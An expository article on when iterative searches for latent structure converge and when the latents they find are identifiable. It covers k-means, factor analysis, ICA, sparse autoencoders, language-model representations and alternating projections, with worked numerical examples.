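# Convergence guarantees for iterative procedures that discover latent structure

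## What it means for a search for hidden structure to converge

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that researchers don't observe directly but infer from, or define over, the data they do observe. If a botanist's notebook records petal lengths but not species, species is a latent. Fitting a model with latents poses a circular problem. The botanist could easily work out each species' typical petal length from the flowers' species, or guess each flower's species fairly well from the typical lengths, but starts out knowing neither.

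When two groups of unknowns depend on each other, many procedures start by guessing. An alternating method holds one group fixed, solves for the other, then swaps and repeats. Statisticians have used such methods since the 1950s and have argued for about as long over what they find. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks now face a closely related problem, because they too are looking for unlabelled variables.

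### Two groups and five measurements

Suppose a researcher has five measurements, −4, −2, −0.1, 1.5 and 2.5, and believes that they come from two groups. The latent variable is the group each measurement belongs to. The standard procedure, k-means (or Lloyd's algorithm), starts from two guessed centres. It assigns each measurement to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its measurements, and repeats until no assignment changes.

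An objective is a number that scores every candidate answer. For k-means it is the sum of squared distances from the points to their centres,

$$f(P,C)=\sum_{n}\left(x_n-c_{P(n)}\right)^2,$$

where $P(n)$ is the group of point $n$ and $C$ is the list of centres. Lower is better.

If the centres start at −0.1 and 2.5, the point 1.5 is closer to 2.5, so the first pass produces the groups {−4, −2, −0.1} and {1.5, 2.5}, with averages of about −2.03 and 2. On the second pass, the point −0.1 lies 1.93 from the left centre and 2.1 from the right one, so it stays in the left group, and the other points also keep their groups. The procedure has reached a fixed point, a setting that its update leaves unchanged. The objective at this fixed point is 8.11.

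A better split puts −0.1 in the right-hand group, which gives centres at −3 and 1.3 and an objective of 5.44, the lowest of any split of these five points. The same procedure reaches this split in one pass when it starts from −4 and 2.5.

The first run misses it because each half of the loop holds the other half's result fixed. With the centres held at −2.03 and 2, moving −0.1 to the other cluster makes the score worse. The score improves only if the centres move too. Alternating methods tend to stop at a partial minimum, a solution that cannot be improved by changing either group of unknowns alone. Jain and Kar (2017), in *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning*, treat k-means as one case of a general scheme, alternating minimisation, and call the scheme's stopping points "bistable". A problem can have several such points, each with its own basin of attraction, the set of starting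 points from which the procedure ends there.

### Four questions behind one word

"The algorithm converges" is a sentence that can be true of both runs above, which is a good reason to be suspicious of it. It runs together four questions:

1. Does the procedure settle?
2. Does it settle at the best value of its objective?
3. Does only one latent reach that value, apart from harmless changes?
4. Does that latent correspond to something real in the source of the data?

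For k-means, settling is the easy part. Write $x$ and $y$ for the two groups of unknowns and $t$ for the number of the pass. Each half-step picks the best option available to it, so

$$f(x^{t+1},y^{t+1})\le f(x^{t+1},y^{t})\le f(x^{t},y^{t}),$$

and the objective never rises. There are also only finitely many ways to divide a finite data set. *Clustering with Distributed Data* (2019) combines these two facts to show that the loop must stop in finite time, given a consistent rule for ties. When the unknowns vary continuously the argument gives less. A falling quantity with a floor under it approaches some value, but the settings behind that value may go on drifting. Random samplers never come to rest at all, and for them "settling" has to mean that the distribution of their states stops changing.

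Whether the procedure reaches the best value is a separate question, and researchers treated it carelessly for decades. Textbooks and papers commonly say that k-means reaches at least a local optimum, and many of them cite a 1984 proof by Selim and Ismail. *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (Li, Metel and Takeda, 2025) shows that this proof establishes only that the procedure stops. The step to local optimality relies on a condition that holds for convex (bowl-shaped) functions, but the function here is concave. The paper's counterexample is the data set above with 0 in place of −0.1. The procedure stops with centres at −2 and 2. The point 0 is exactly halfway between them, and the tie-breaking rule leaves it in the left group, with an objective of 8.5. This is not a local optimum, because if a point can belong partly to each group, moving any fraction of the point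 0 to the right group and recomputing the centres lowers the objective. The objective falls to 5.17 when the whole point has moved.

That example needs a tie, and ties are rare in real measurements. Li and colleagues also prove that if every point has a single nearest centre and no group is empty, the stopping place is a local optimum in this fractional sense. The version with −0.1 meets that condition and still stops at 8.11, a spurious optimum that no small change improves, even though 5.44 was available. Trying to move single points between groups after the loop has stopped fixes this example, but does not guarantee the best answer in general. Finding the best k-means solution is NP-hard, and no known efficient method does it for every data set.

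How much this matters depends on how bad the spurious optima are. *Local Search k-means++ with Foresight* (2024) points out that they can be arbitrarily bad. *Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (2020) is more encouraging about data that come from well-separated groups. Every local minimum is then partly right, with some centres landing on true group centres and others on the average of several true centres. A researcher who stops at such a minimum has some real groups and some false mergers, and the output doesn't show which are which.

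A method converges globally if it reaches the best solution from any, or almost any, starting point, and locally if it does so only from a starting point already close to that solution. Local convergence theorems are much more common, but they leave the user to find a good starting point.

Whether the discovered structure is real is a separate question from whether the search converges. Suppose k-means is used to divide measurements from a single normal distribution into two groups. The best split is at the mean, with the centres about 0.8 standard deviations to either side. The procedure settles, it can reach the best value, and only one division of the distribution achieves that value, yet the population does not contain two distinct groups.

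Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the groups were for. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) distinguishes "realist" aims, where the researcher wants clusters that match some real structure, from "constructive" aims, where the researcher wants a convenient division even if it matches no real boundary. A clothing manufacturer can reasonably divide a bell curve into sizes, but a biologist who announces two species on the same evidence has made a mistake. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that truth in cluster analysis depends on context and aims, so researchers should state which idea of a "true" cluster they are using. This seems right, and the fourth question is still meaningful, but someone has to say what "real" would mean in a given case before any evidence can help answer it.

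### Harmless changes, harmful ambiguity and degenerate solutions

The third question allows for harmless changes, such as relabelling the groups. In the five-point example, calling the left group "A" and the right group "B" gives the same answer as the reverse. With $k$ groups there are $k!$ such relabellings, all with the same objective, because relabelling changes only the names.

Sign and scale come in with models that build each data point out of directions. Let a data point $x$ be a vector, and write it as

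$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots = Dz.$$

The directions $d_i$ are called atoms, the collection $D$ is a dictionary, and the list of amounts $z$ is the code for that data point. Doubling an atom and halving its coefficient leaves $x$ unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both. These changes are also harmless, since the atom still lies along the same line. Researchers usually remove them by convention, giving every atom length one and often requiring non-negative coefficients.

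Rotation is the harmful case. For any rotation $R$,

$$Dz = (DR)(R^{\top}z),$$

so a rotated dictionary with a counter-rotated code rebuilds every data point exactly as well. Suppose the original atoms are the two axes of a plane and the data points are (3, 0) and (0, 2). Turn the atoms by 45 degrees and the codes become roughly (2.12, −2.12) and (1.41, 1.41). The fit is still perfect. But if the axes had stood for temperature and pressure, the new atoms stand for two mixtures of temperature and pressure, and nothing in the reconstruction error favours one description over the other. Grouping has its own version of the trouble. Four points at the corners of a square split equally well into left and right or into top and bottom, and more data from the same four corners would not break the tie.

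An extra assumption can break the rotational tie. Each data point uses a single atom in the original code but both atoms after the rotation, so a rule that prefers sparse codes, those with few non-zero entries, picks out the original axes. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives this as the intuitive reason why sparsity can turn an arbitrary set of coordinates into candidate features. He also notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A latent is identifiable when the distribution of the data determines it apart from harmless changes, and this property has its own body of theorems.

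A solution can also be degenerate, meaning that its latent carries no usable information. If the five-point example starts with centres at 0 and 10, all five points are nearest to the first centre, which moves to −0.42, and the second centre never receives a point. The procedure reaches a fixed point after one pass, with an objective of 27.63 and every point in one group. Two components that have merged into one are degenerate in the same way. Such solutions can be stable, so checking whether the procedure has settled will not detect them.

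### Features inside a neural network

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. In a language model, a layer's activation at one word or word-piece might be a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Researchers can record as many of these vectors as they like, but the vectors have no labels showing which numbers represent variables such as whether the text is in Korean or whether a sentence is a question. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings, has to infer these variables.

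Individual neurons, one for each entry of the activation vector, are often poor candidates for the hidden structure because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Features would then be directions in activation space, the space of possible activation vectors, and a neuron would respond to some degree to every feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

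This idea is the linear representation hypothesis. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) states it as a set of conditions. An activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of unit-length directions from a dictionary that has far more directions than the space has dimensions. The directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and only a few have non-zero weight for any one activation. If these conditions hold, finding the features means recovering both the directions and the weights from the activations alone. This is the dictionary problem of the previous paragraphs at a much larger scale.

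In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) reserve "feature" for a concept that the model operates on, and use "latent" for a learned direction that may or may not encode one. Many other papers use "feature" for both. Without this distinction, a sentence such as "we found a feature for deception" assumes an answer to the fourth question.

### Sparse autoencoders

A popular tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild another network's activations from a few active atoms out of a large dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code,

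$$z=\sigma\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big),$$

and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation,

$$\hat{x}=W_d z+b_d.$$

The columns of the matrix $W_d$ are the atoms, $W_e$ holds the encoder's weights, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of the code to zero. Two common choices are ReLU, which zeroes negative entries, and TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and zeroes the rest.

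With ReLU, the usual training objective is

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|,$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is a penalty on the size of the code, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. TopK enforces sparsity directly and can do without the penalty. The scale ambiguity matters in practice here: without a limit on the length of the atoms, training could shrink every code and stretch every atom to match, lowering the penalty while the code became no sparser. Fixing the atoms at unit length closes that loophole.

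Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. Some units stopped activating during training, a degenerate outcome much like the empty group in k-means, so the team periodically reset them.

Most classical dictionary learning algorithms alternate between two steps. As Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) describe in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, they hold the dictionary fixed while solving for the codes of many data points, then update the dictionary, and repeat. Gradient descent instead adjusts an SAE's encoder and decoder together, repeatedly nudging all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss on a batch of data. Because neither half is solved while the other is held fixed, the chain of inequalities that forces k-means to stop does not apply.

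An SAE's codes are also more constrained than those in classical dictionary learning, because one shared encoder must produce every code in a single pass, while a classical method can choose the best code for each activation separately. Mencattini and colleagues note that the SAE's codes may therefore be worse than the best sparse codes for the same dictionary. Bricken and colleagues accepted the weaker method because it scales to very large data sets and because they worried that iterative dictionary learning might be "too strong", recovering features from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

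All four questions apply to an SAE, and a low loss does not settle them. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show solutions with essentially zero reconstruction loss that recover none of the true features. To test uniqueness without knowing the true features, Nelson and colleagues propose training twice, independently, and checking whether the two dictionaries and their codes agree apart from order and sign. Poor agreement rules out reliable recovery of the true features, but good agreement does not establish it, because two runs can reach the same wrong solution, just as two runs of k-means will split a bell curve in the same place.

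Interpretability has an advantage over most cluster analysis in testing whether the structure it finds is real, because researchers can intervene on the source of the data. An SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could in principle reflect patterns in the text that play no part in the network's behaviour. Bricken and colleagues tested what individual latents do. One is active mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where this latent fires. In the examples they display, removing it from the activations made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is decent evidence that the latent tracks something the network uses, although they say they picked this and similar cases because they were easy to analyse. They take no position on whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are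 only a convenient description after the fact.

The answer now matters in practice. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a workflow in which researchers collect transcripts of worrying model behaviour, look for important SAE latents active in them, such as those for distress or evaluation awareness, and use those latents as probes to monitor other transcripts. A probe built on an arbitrary direction would also produce readings, so readings alone don't show that the search found real structure.

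## Which latents the data can determine at all

Even if an alternating method converges to the best possible value of its objective, interpreting the result requires knowing whether a different latent would score equally well. That depends on the model and the data, not on the procedure.

Write $p_\theta$ for the distribution of the observed data when the model has parameters $\theta$. In the classical definition, a model is identifiable if

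$$p_\theta=p_{\theta'}\;\Longrightarrow\;\theta=\theta'.$$

Neural networks almost never meet this standard. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the network's function. Researchers therefore use a weaker requirement, which Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) state in general form in *All or None*: a model is identifiable up to an equivalence relation $\sim$ if $p_\theta=p_{\theta'}$ implies $\theta\sim\theta'$. The relation specifies which changes the researcher will ignore, so "identifiable" means little unless the relation is stated. It might allow only reordering of the latents, or it might allow any invertible linear map, which is far more permissive.

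No algorithm can make up for a lack of identifiability. Two settings, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, may differ in a way the researcher cares about but produce the same data distribution. An algorithm receives samples, and perhaps some random numbers of its own. These inputs have the same distribution whichever setting is true, so the output does too. If the algorithm returns $\theta$ 70% of the time when $\theta$ is right, it also returns $\theta$ 70% of the time when $\theta'$ is right. More samples don't help, because they also have the same distribution under both settings.

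### The rotation problem

Factor analysis explains many measurements, such as exam scores, by a few unobserved factors:

$$x=Az+\varepsilon.$$

Here $z$ is a vector of independent Gaussian latents with variance one, $A$ holds the strength of each latent's effect on each measurement, and $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise with covariance $\Psi$. The data are then Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $AA^\top+\Psi$, and a Gaussian with mean zero has no other properties to measure. Now replace $A$ by $AR$ for any rotation $R$. Since $RR^\top$ is the identity,

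$$(AR)(AR)^\top=ARR^\top A^\top=AA^\top,$$

and the data distribution is exactly what it was. Take two exams and two abilities:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad AR=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\2.2&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $A$ and $AR$ give the covariance $\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$. Under $A$, each exam score depends mostly on its own ability and partly on the other. Under $AR$, one general ability raises both scores by similar amounts, and a second ability lowers the first score and slightly raises the second. These are different theories of what the exams measure, and no number of exam scores could distinguish them.

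The rotated latents $R^\top z$ are again independent Gaussians with variance one, so the researcher can't object to them as they could to a sparse dictionary's rotated codes, which were less sparse. A fitting procedure will still converge, but the rotation it reaches depends on where it started. A convention can make the answer reproducible by forcing a single rotation, for instance by requiring the top-right entry of $A$ to be zero and the diagonal entries to be positive. In the example, the convention alone determines the rotation, which gives $\begin{pmatrix}2.24&0\\1.79&1.34\end{pmatrix}$, a third theory in which the first exam involves only one ability.

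### Two ways to break the tie

The trouble comes from the Gaussian's rotational symmetry. Suppose instead that each latent is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability, so that $z$ lands on one of the four corners of a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the four points are (±1.41, 0) and (0, ±1.41). The covariance is unchanged, but whenever one rotated coordinate is non-zero, the other is zero. The rotated coordinates therefore depend on each other, and a researcher who assumes independent latents can reject them. Statistics beyond the covariance can detect the difference, since the average of $z_1^2z_2^2$ is 1 before the rotation and 0 after it.

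Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which the data look independent. Comon's 1994 theorem covers noiseless data $x=Az$ with an invertible $A$. If the latents are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine $A$ up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. If two latents were Gaussian, the data could not determine their columns, because rotating the two latents, once scaled to equal variance, leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Standard versions of ICA force their outputs to be uncorrelated, so if the true latents are correlated, the method will return other variables without warning.

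A third measurement of the same latent can also break the tie, even when the latent is just a class label. Consider imperfect medical tests for a disease that nobody can diagnose with certainty. With two yes/no tests, the table of results has four cells and three free numbers. There are five unknowns: the share of people who are sick, and each test's positive rate among the sick and among the healthy. A third test brings both counts to seven. Matching counts prove nothing by themselves, but a theorem that Kruskal published in 1977 supplies the missing condition. If test results are independent within each class, the joint probabilities form a three-way array,

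$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\pi_i\,P(x_1\mid i)\,P(x_2\mid i)\,P(x_3\mid i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of class $i$. Let $k_j$ be the largest number such that every set of $k_j$ classes has linearly independent response distributions on variable $j$. When every class has some members, the array determines all the terms, up to their order, if

$$k_1+k_2+k_3\ge 2r+2.$$

For two classes and three informative yes/no tests, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which just meets the condition. If one test comes up positive equally often in the sick and the healthy, its $k_j$ drops to 1 and the condition fails, as it should, because only two of the tests then give any information about the class.

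Allman, Matias and Rhodes linked Kruskal's arrays to latent class models in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008). They observed that the condition amounts to polynomial inequalities in the parameters, so when the variables have enough possible values for the number of classes, it holds generically, meaning everywhere except on a set of parameter values with zero volume. They handle more than three variables by combining them into three groups. For example, five yes/no items grouped as two, two and one behave like three variables with 4, 4 and 2 values, and 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 meets the requirement for four classes.

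Generic identifiability is a limited guarantee. A barely informative test satisfies the condition, but a researcher might need an enormous sample to estimate the model accurately. If the tests share a source of error, the model doesn't hold. Even in the best case, the data can't show which of the two classes is the sick one.

### When the mixing is curved

Both results assume a restricted map from latents to data. Nonlinear ICA allows any invertible map $x=f(z)$, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence then no longer determines the latents. Height and weight illustrate their construction. Suppose we replace each person's height with its percentile in the population, and each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The two new variables are independent, because weight percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, and together they determine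 the original height and weight exactly. Starting with weight gives a different pair with the same properties. Requiring the latents to be non-Gaussian doesn't help either, because stretching each variable separately can give it any continuous distribution.

Machine learning researchers met this problem when trying to learn disentangled representations, in which each latent tracks one factor of variation, such as an object's size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that for any two or more independent latents with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the latents' distribution while making every new latent depend on every old one. One such map stretches each axis until the latents are Gaussian, rotates them, and undoes the stretching. The rest of the model can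 undo the map, so the distribution of the data stays the same. A representation that is disentangled for one model is therefore completely entangled for another that fits the data equally well.

Despite the theorem, a method's built-in preferences might happen to suit real images, so Locatello and colleagues tested that too. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress each input into a distribution over a few latents and then rebuild the input from it. They trained 12,600 models, covering six variants at six regularisation strengths with 50 random seeds on each of seven image data sets with known factors. They then scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. The random seed and the regularisation strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the good models without the true labels, even when they carried over settings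 that had worked on other data sets. As regularisation grew, the correlations among randomly sampled latents generally shrank, as intended, but those among the average latents, which people use as the representation, generally rose.

A longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled by one measure and not by another. The models were small, with ten latents each, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but choosing among good fits without labels is still difficult.

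Extra observations can help determine the latents. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) assume that each data point comes with an observed auxiliary variable $u$, such as a time index or a class label. The latents are independent given $u$, and their distributions change with $u$. To see why this helps, suppose both latents are Gaussian with variance 1 in one group of data points, while in another group the first latent has variance 4. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees leaves them independent in the first group but gives them a correlation of 0.6 in size in the second. A false set of latents must now be independent in both groups, which is a much harder condition to meet. If only the means of the Gaussians differed between groups, the rotated latents would be independent in both, and the rotation could not be detected. Khemakhem and colleagues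 exclude roughly this case to get their stronger result, in which the data determine the latents up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one. Without that exclusion, an unknown linear mixture also remains.

Another repair is to restrict $f$. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) assumes that $f$ nearly preserves distances, as when a white square slides across a black background and each small step changes the same number of pixels. The percentile trick distorts distances too much to meet this assumption. If the latents are also independent and non-Gaussian, and an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly while nearly preserving distances, then applying ICA to its learned latents approximately recovers the true ones up to order and sign. Across four image data sets, adding ICA raised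 the average score for "each latent encodes one factor" from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method tested. These are best-case figures because the researchers selected models using the true factors, and Locatello and colleagues found no good substitute for those labels.

### What the predictions of a language model determine

A language model turns a text $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ at its last layer. Each possible next token $y$ (a word or word-piece) has a vector of its own, $g(y)$, called its unembedding, and the model predicts

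$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

Roeder and colleagues prove that if two such models make identical predictions, their last-layer vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map. The proof is short. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the denominators cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, leaving

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)}=\big(g(a)-g(b)\big)^\top f(x).$$

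A second model with the same predictions, $f'$ and $g'$, must give the same number. Let the vectors have $M$ entries, choose $M$ pairs of tokens, and collect the differences as the columns of matrices $L$ and $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$ for every text, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x)=Bf(x),\qquad B=(L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top.$$

The matrix $B$ is the same for every text. The diversity condition, as Roeder and colleagues call it, requires that suitable token pairs exist. This needs at least $M+1$ tokens, and a model such as GPT-2 has about 50,000, far more than the dimension of its vectors.

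They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that, up to a linear transformation, the models' last layers were much more similar to one another than three earlier layers were. This fits the theorem but doesn't quite test it, because the four models have vectors of different dimensions and don't make identical predictions.

Marconato and colleagues drop both the diversity condition and the assumption of equal lengths. The predictions then determine, up to a linear map, only the part of $f(x)$ that affects them. A component perpendicular to all the differences $g(a)-g(b)$ never changes a prediction, so it can vary freely. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains why this matters for models that reason by feeding their latent vectors back into themselves. Even if a predictor is optimal on tokens, its latents can still drift in these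 directions, so good next-token scores don't guarantee good latents.

Exact equality of predictions is the more troubling assumption, because two trained models never achieve it. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) construct pairs of models whose predictions become arbitrarily close even though no linear map relates their representations. They measure closeness by KL divergence, the gap between distributions that ordinary training reduces. In their example, it falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while linear similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, never exceeds 0.001. This happens because KL divergence gives almost no weight to very unlikely labels, although their log-probabilities help determine the geometry of the representations.

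The effect also appears in trained models. Two networks trained on the same photographs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a similarity of only 0.55. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. Both networks represented ten categories in only two dimensions, which probably makes such rearrangements more likely than in a large model.

In a successor paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) trained a "teacher" network on bird images and then trained "student" networks to imitate its predictions. Linear classifiers could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representation with 92% accuracy. Students trained with KL divergence identified the birds slightly better than the teacher, 93% against 91%, but their attribute accuracy was only 6%, where guessing would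 give 3%. Students trained to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, reached an attribute accuracy of up to 75%. This agrees with the paper's main theorem, which bounds the difference between representations by the distance between logits. The experiments didn't include language models, and other researchers have found linear similarity among models trained in the ordinary way. If that similarity is general, something besides the closeness of predictions must produce it, perhaps the dynamics of training.

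Nelson and colleagues show that models with identical outputs also have the same representations in layers before the last, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error that depends on how much the later layers distort distances. They concede that this distortion is hard to measure. They also aligned two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average error, as a fraction of the representation's width, was 0.219 with the best reordering of coordinates and 0.131 with the best linear map.

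### Why a linear map leaves the features open

Suppose a model's last layer has two coordinates, $a$ for how French a text is and $b$ for how much it resembles a question. Another model could store $(a+b,\;b)$ instead. If the first model's vector for a token is $(g_1,g_2)$, let the second model use $(g_1,\;g_2-g_1)$. Then

$$(a+b)g_1+b(g_2-g_1)=ag_1+bg_2,$$

so the two models agree about every token after every text. The first coordinate means "French" in one model and "French plus question" in the other.

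Some properties survive the change. A linear probe can read $a$ from the first model, and another can read it from the second by subtracting one coordinate from the other. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a linear property like this holds either in all the models with the same predictions or in none of them. The same guarantee covers a probe for any mixture of features, such as 0.3 times French plus 0.7 times question, so the theorem fixes the space in which features might lie but doesn't identify them. The change doesn't preserve angles, however. The directions that represent the two features are perpendicular in the first model and 45 degrees apart in the second, so the nearly perpendicular features of the linear representation hypothesis can't follow from a model's predictions alone.

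ICA could in principle narrow the choice of latents, since under its assumptions only their order and sign remain undetermined. On the Pythia pair, it closed 25% of the gap between the best reordering and the best rigid alignment. Even perfect agreement between training runs would be only what Nelson and colleagues call statistical identifiability. Structural identifiability, a match with the latents that generated the data, requires further assumptions about how the data were generated.

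Sparsity is a more promising way to choose among representations that differ by a linear map. If $f(x)=Dz$ with a sparse code $z$, then $Bf(x)=(BD)z$, so the transformed representation has the same code with dictionary $BD$. This helps only if the sparse decomposition is unique, which requires further conditions on the dictionary and the data. The order-and-sign standard that Nelson and colleagues set for sparse autoencoders is far stricter than anything a language model's predictions can guarantee.

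## Alternating projections and alternating minimisation

Even when the data single out one latent, a procedure still has to find it. The oldest convergence theorems for alternating methods treat a geometric version of this search, in which the answer is a point that lies in two sets at once. One set might hold everything that agrees with the measurements, and the other everything that the model allows. The method of alternating projections starts from any point, moves to the nearest point of set $A$, then to the nearest point of set $B$, and repeats:

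$$y_{k+1}=\Pi_A(x_k),\qquad x_{k+1}=\Pi_B(y_{k+1}).$$

Here $\Pi_A(x)$, the projection of $x$ onto $A$, is the point of $A$ nearest to $x$.

### Lines, planes and convex sets

Let the sets $A$ and $B$ be two lines that cross at the origin at an angle $\theta$. From a point on $B$ at distance $r$ from the origin, the nearest point of $A$ lies at distance $r\cos\theta$, and projecting back onto $B$ multiplies the distance by another $\cos\theta$. Each full cycle therefore multiplies the error by $\cos^2\theta$. At 60° the factor is 0.25, and four cycles cut the error more than a hundredfold. At 5° the factor is 0.992, and a hundredfold reduction takes about 600 cycles. Each of these cycles moves the point by less than 1% of its remaining distance, so a rule that stops when the change falls below 1% would end the run after one cycle, with the error almost intact.

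Von Neumann proved the general result that alternating projections between two subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts through the origin) converge to the point of their intersection nearest to the start. Noferini and Poloni (2026), in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*, sketch a short proof. They choose perpendicular axes within each subspace so that each axis is perpendicular to all but at most one axis of the other subspace. The projections then act on each pair of axes separately, as they would on two lines, and each cycle multiplies that part of the point by $\cos^2\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the two axes. If $\theta_j=0$, the axes coincide and belong to the intersection, so that part never changes. Every other part shrinks to zero, and the smallest non-zero angle, called the Friedrichs angle, sets the overall speed. The same kind of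 angle governs the convergence of the two-variable Gibbs sampler, a random alternating method. In infinitely many dimensions there may be no smallest non-zero angle, and convergence can then be arbitrarily slow, as *The Method of Alternating Projections* (2018) explains.

The theorem guarantees convergence from every starting point, but not always to the same limit. If two planes in three-dimensional space meet along a line, every point on that line belongs to both planes, and the starting point determines which point on the line the procedure converges to, just as it determines the rotation in factor analysis.

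In 1965 Bregman extended the convergence result to closed convex sets that meet. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The limit still lies in both sets, but as Noferini and Poloni point out, it is usually not the nearest such point to the start. Let $A$ be the half-plane $y\le 0$ and $B$ the half-plane $x+y\le 0$. From (2, 1), the procedure moves to (2, 0) and then to (1, −1), where it stops because that point is in both sets. The point in both sets nearest to (2, 1) is (0.5, −0.5). Dykstra's 1983 modification finds the nearest point by recording the displacement that each projection made and adding it back before the next projection onto the same set. It reaches (0.5, −0.5) on the second cycle.

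### Minimising over two blocks of unknowns

Alternating projections minimise the squared distance $\|a-b\|^2$, first over $a$ in $A$ and then over $b$ in $B$. Alternating minimisation does the same with any function $f(x,y)$ of two blocks of unknowns. The method is most convenient when $f$ is biconvex. Gorski, Pfeuffer and Klamroth (2007), in *Biconvex sets and optimization with biconvex functions*, define this as convex in $x$ for every fixed $y$ and convex in $y$ for every fixed $x$. Each half-step is then a convex problem, which standard methods can usually solve, although the whole problem need not be convex. The squared error of a reconstruction $Dz$ is biconvex in the dictionary $D$ and the code $z$, so this structure underlies dictionary learning and, with complications, the training of sparse autoencoders.

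The simplest example is

$$f(x,y)=(xy-1)^2.$$

With $y$ fixed at 4, the best $x$ is 0.25, and the procedure reaches the lowest possible value, zero, in one half-step. With $y$ fixed at 0.5, the best $x$ is 2, which also gives zero. The starting value determines which point on the curve $xy=1$ the procedure reaches. The function is not convex, because it is zero at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) but 0.32 at the point halfway between them.

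At (0, 0) the score is 1. Changing $x$ alone has no effect, because $y$ is zero, and changing $y$ alone has no effect either. The origin is therefore a partial minimum. In symbols, a partial minimum $(x^*,y^*)$ satisfies

$$f(x^*,y^*)\le f(x,y^*)\quad\text{and}\quad f(x^*,y^*)\le f(x^*,y)$$

for all $x$ and $y$. Increasing both together lowers the score, so the origin is a saddle point and not a local minimum. It does little harm here, since any start with $y\neq 0$ avoids it.

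A small penalty on the size of $x$ and $y$ removes the ambiguity of scale and leaves only the ambiguity of sign. For example, $(xy-1)^2+\lambda(x^2+y^2)$ with $\lambda=0.1$ has only two global minimisers, $x=y\approx0.95$ and its negative. But if $\lambda$ is 1 or more, the global minimiser is the degenerate solution $x=y=0$, so a better search would only find that solution more reliably.

Some partial minima trap a whole range of starts, even when the function is convex in both blocks jointly. Take

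$$f(x,y)=x^2+y^2+4|x-y|.$$

If $y$ starts at 1, the best $x$ is 1, since moving $x$ towards zero adds 4 to the score per unit of distance and subtracts at most 2. The best $y$ is then also 1, so the procedure stops with a score of 2, although the score at (0, 0) is zero. It also stops at every other point $(t,t)$ with $t$ between −2 and 2, because lowering the score requires changing $x$ and $y$ together, and each half-step changes only one of them.

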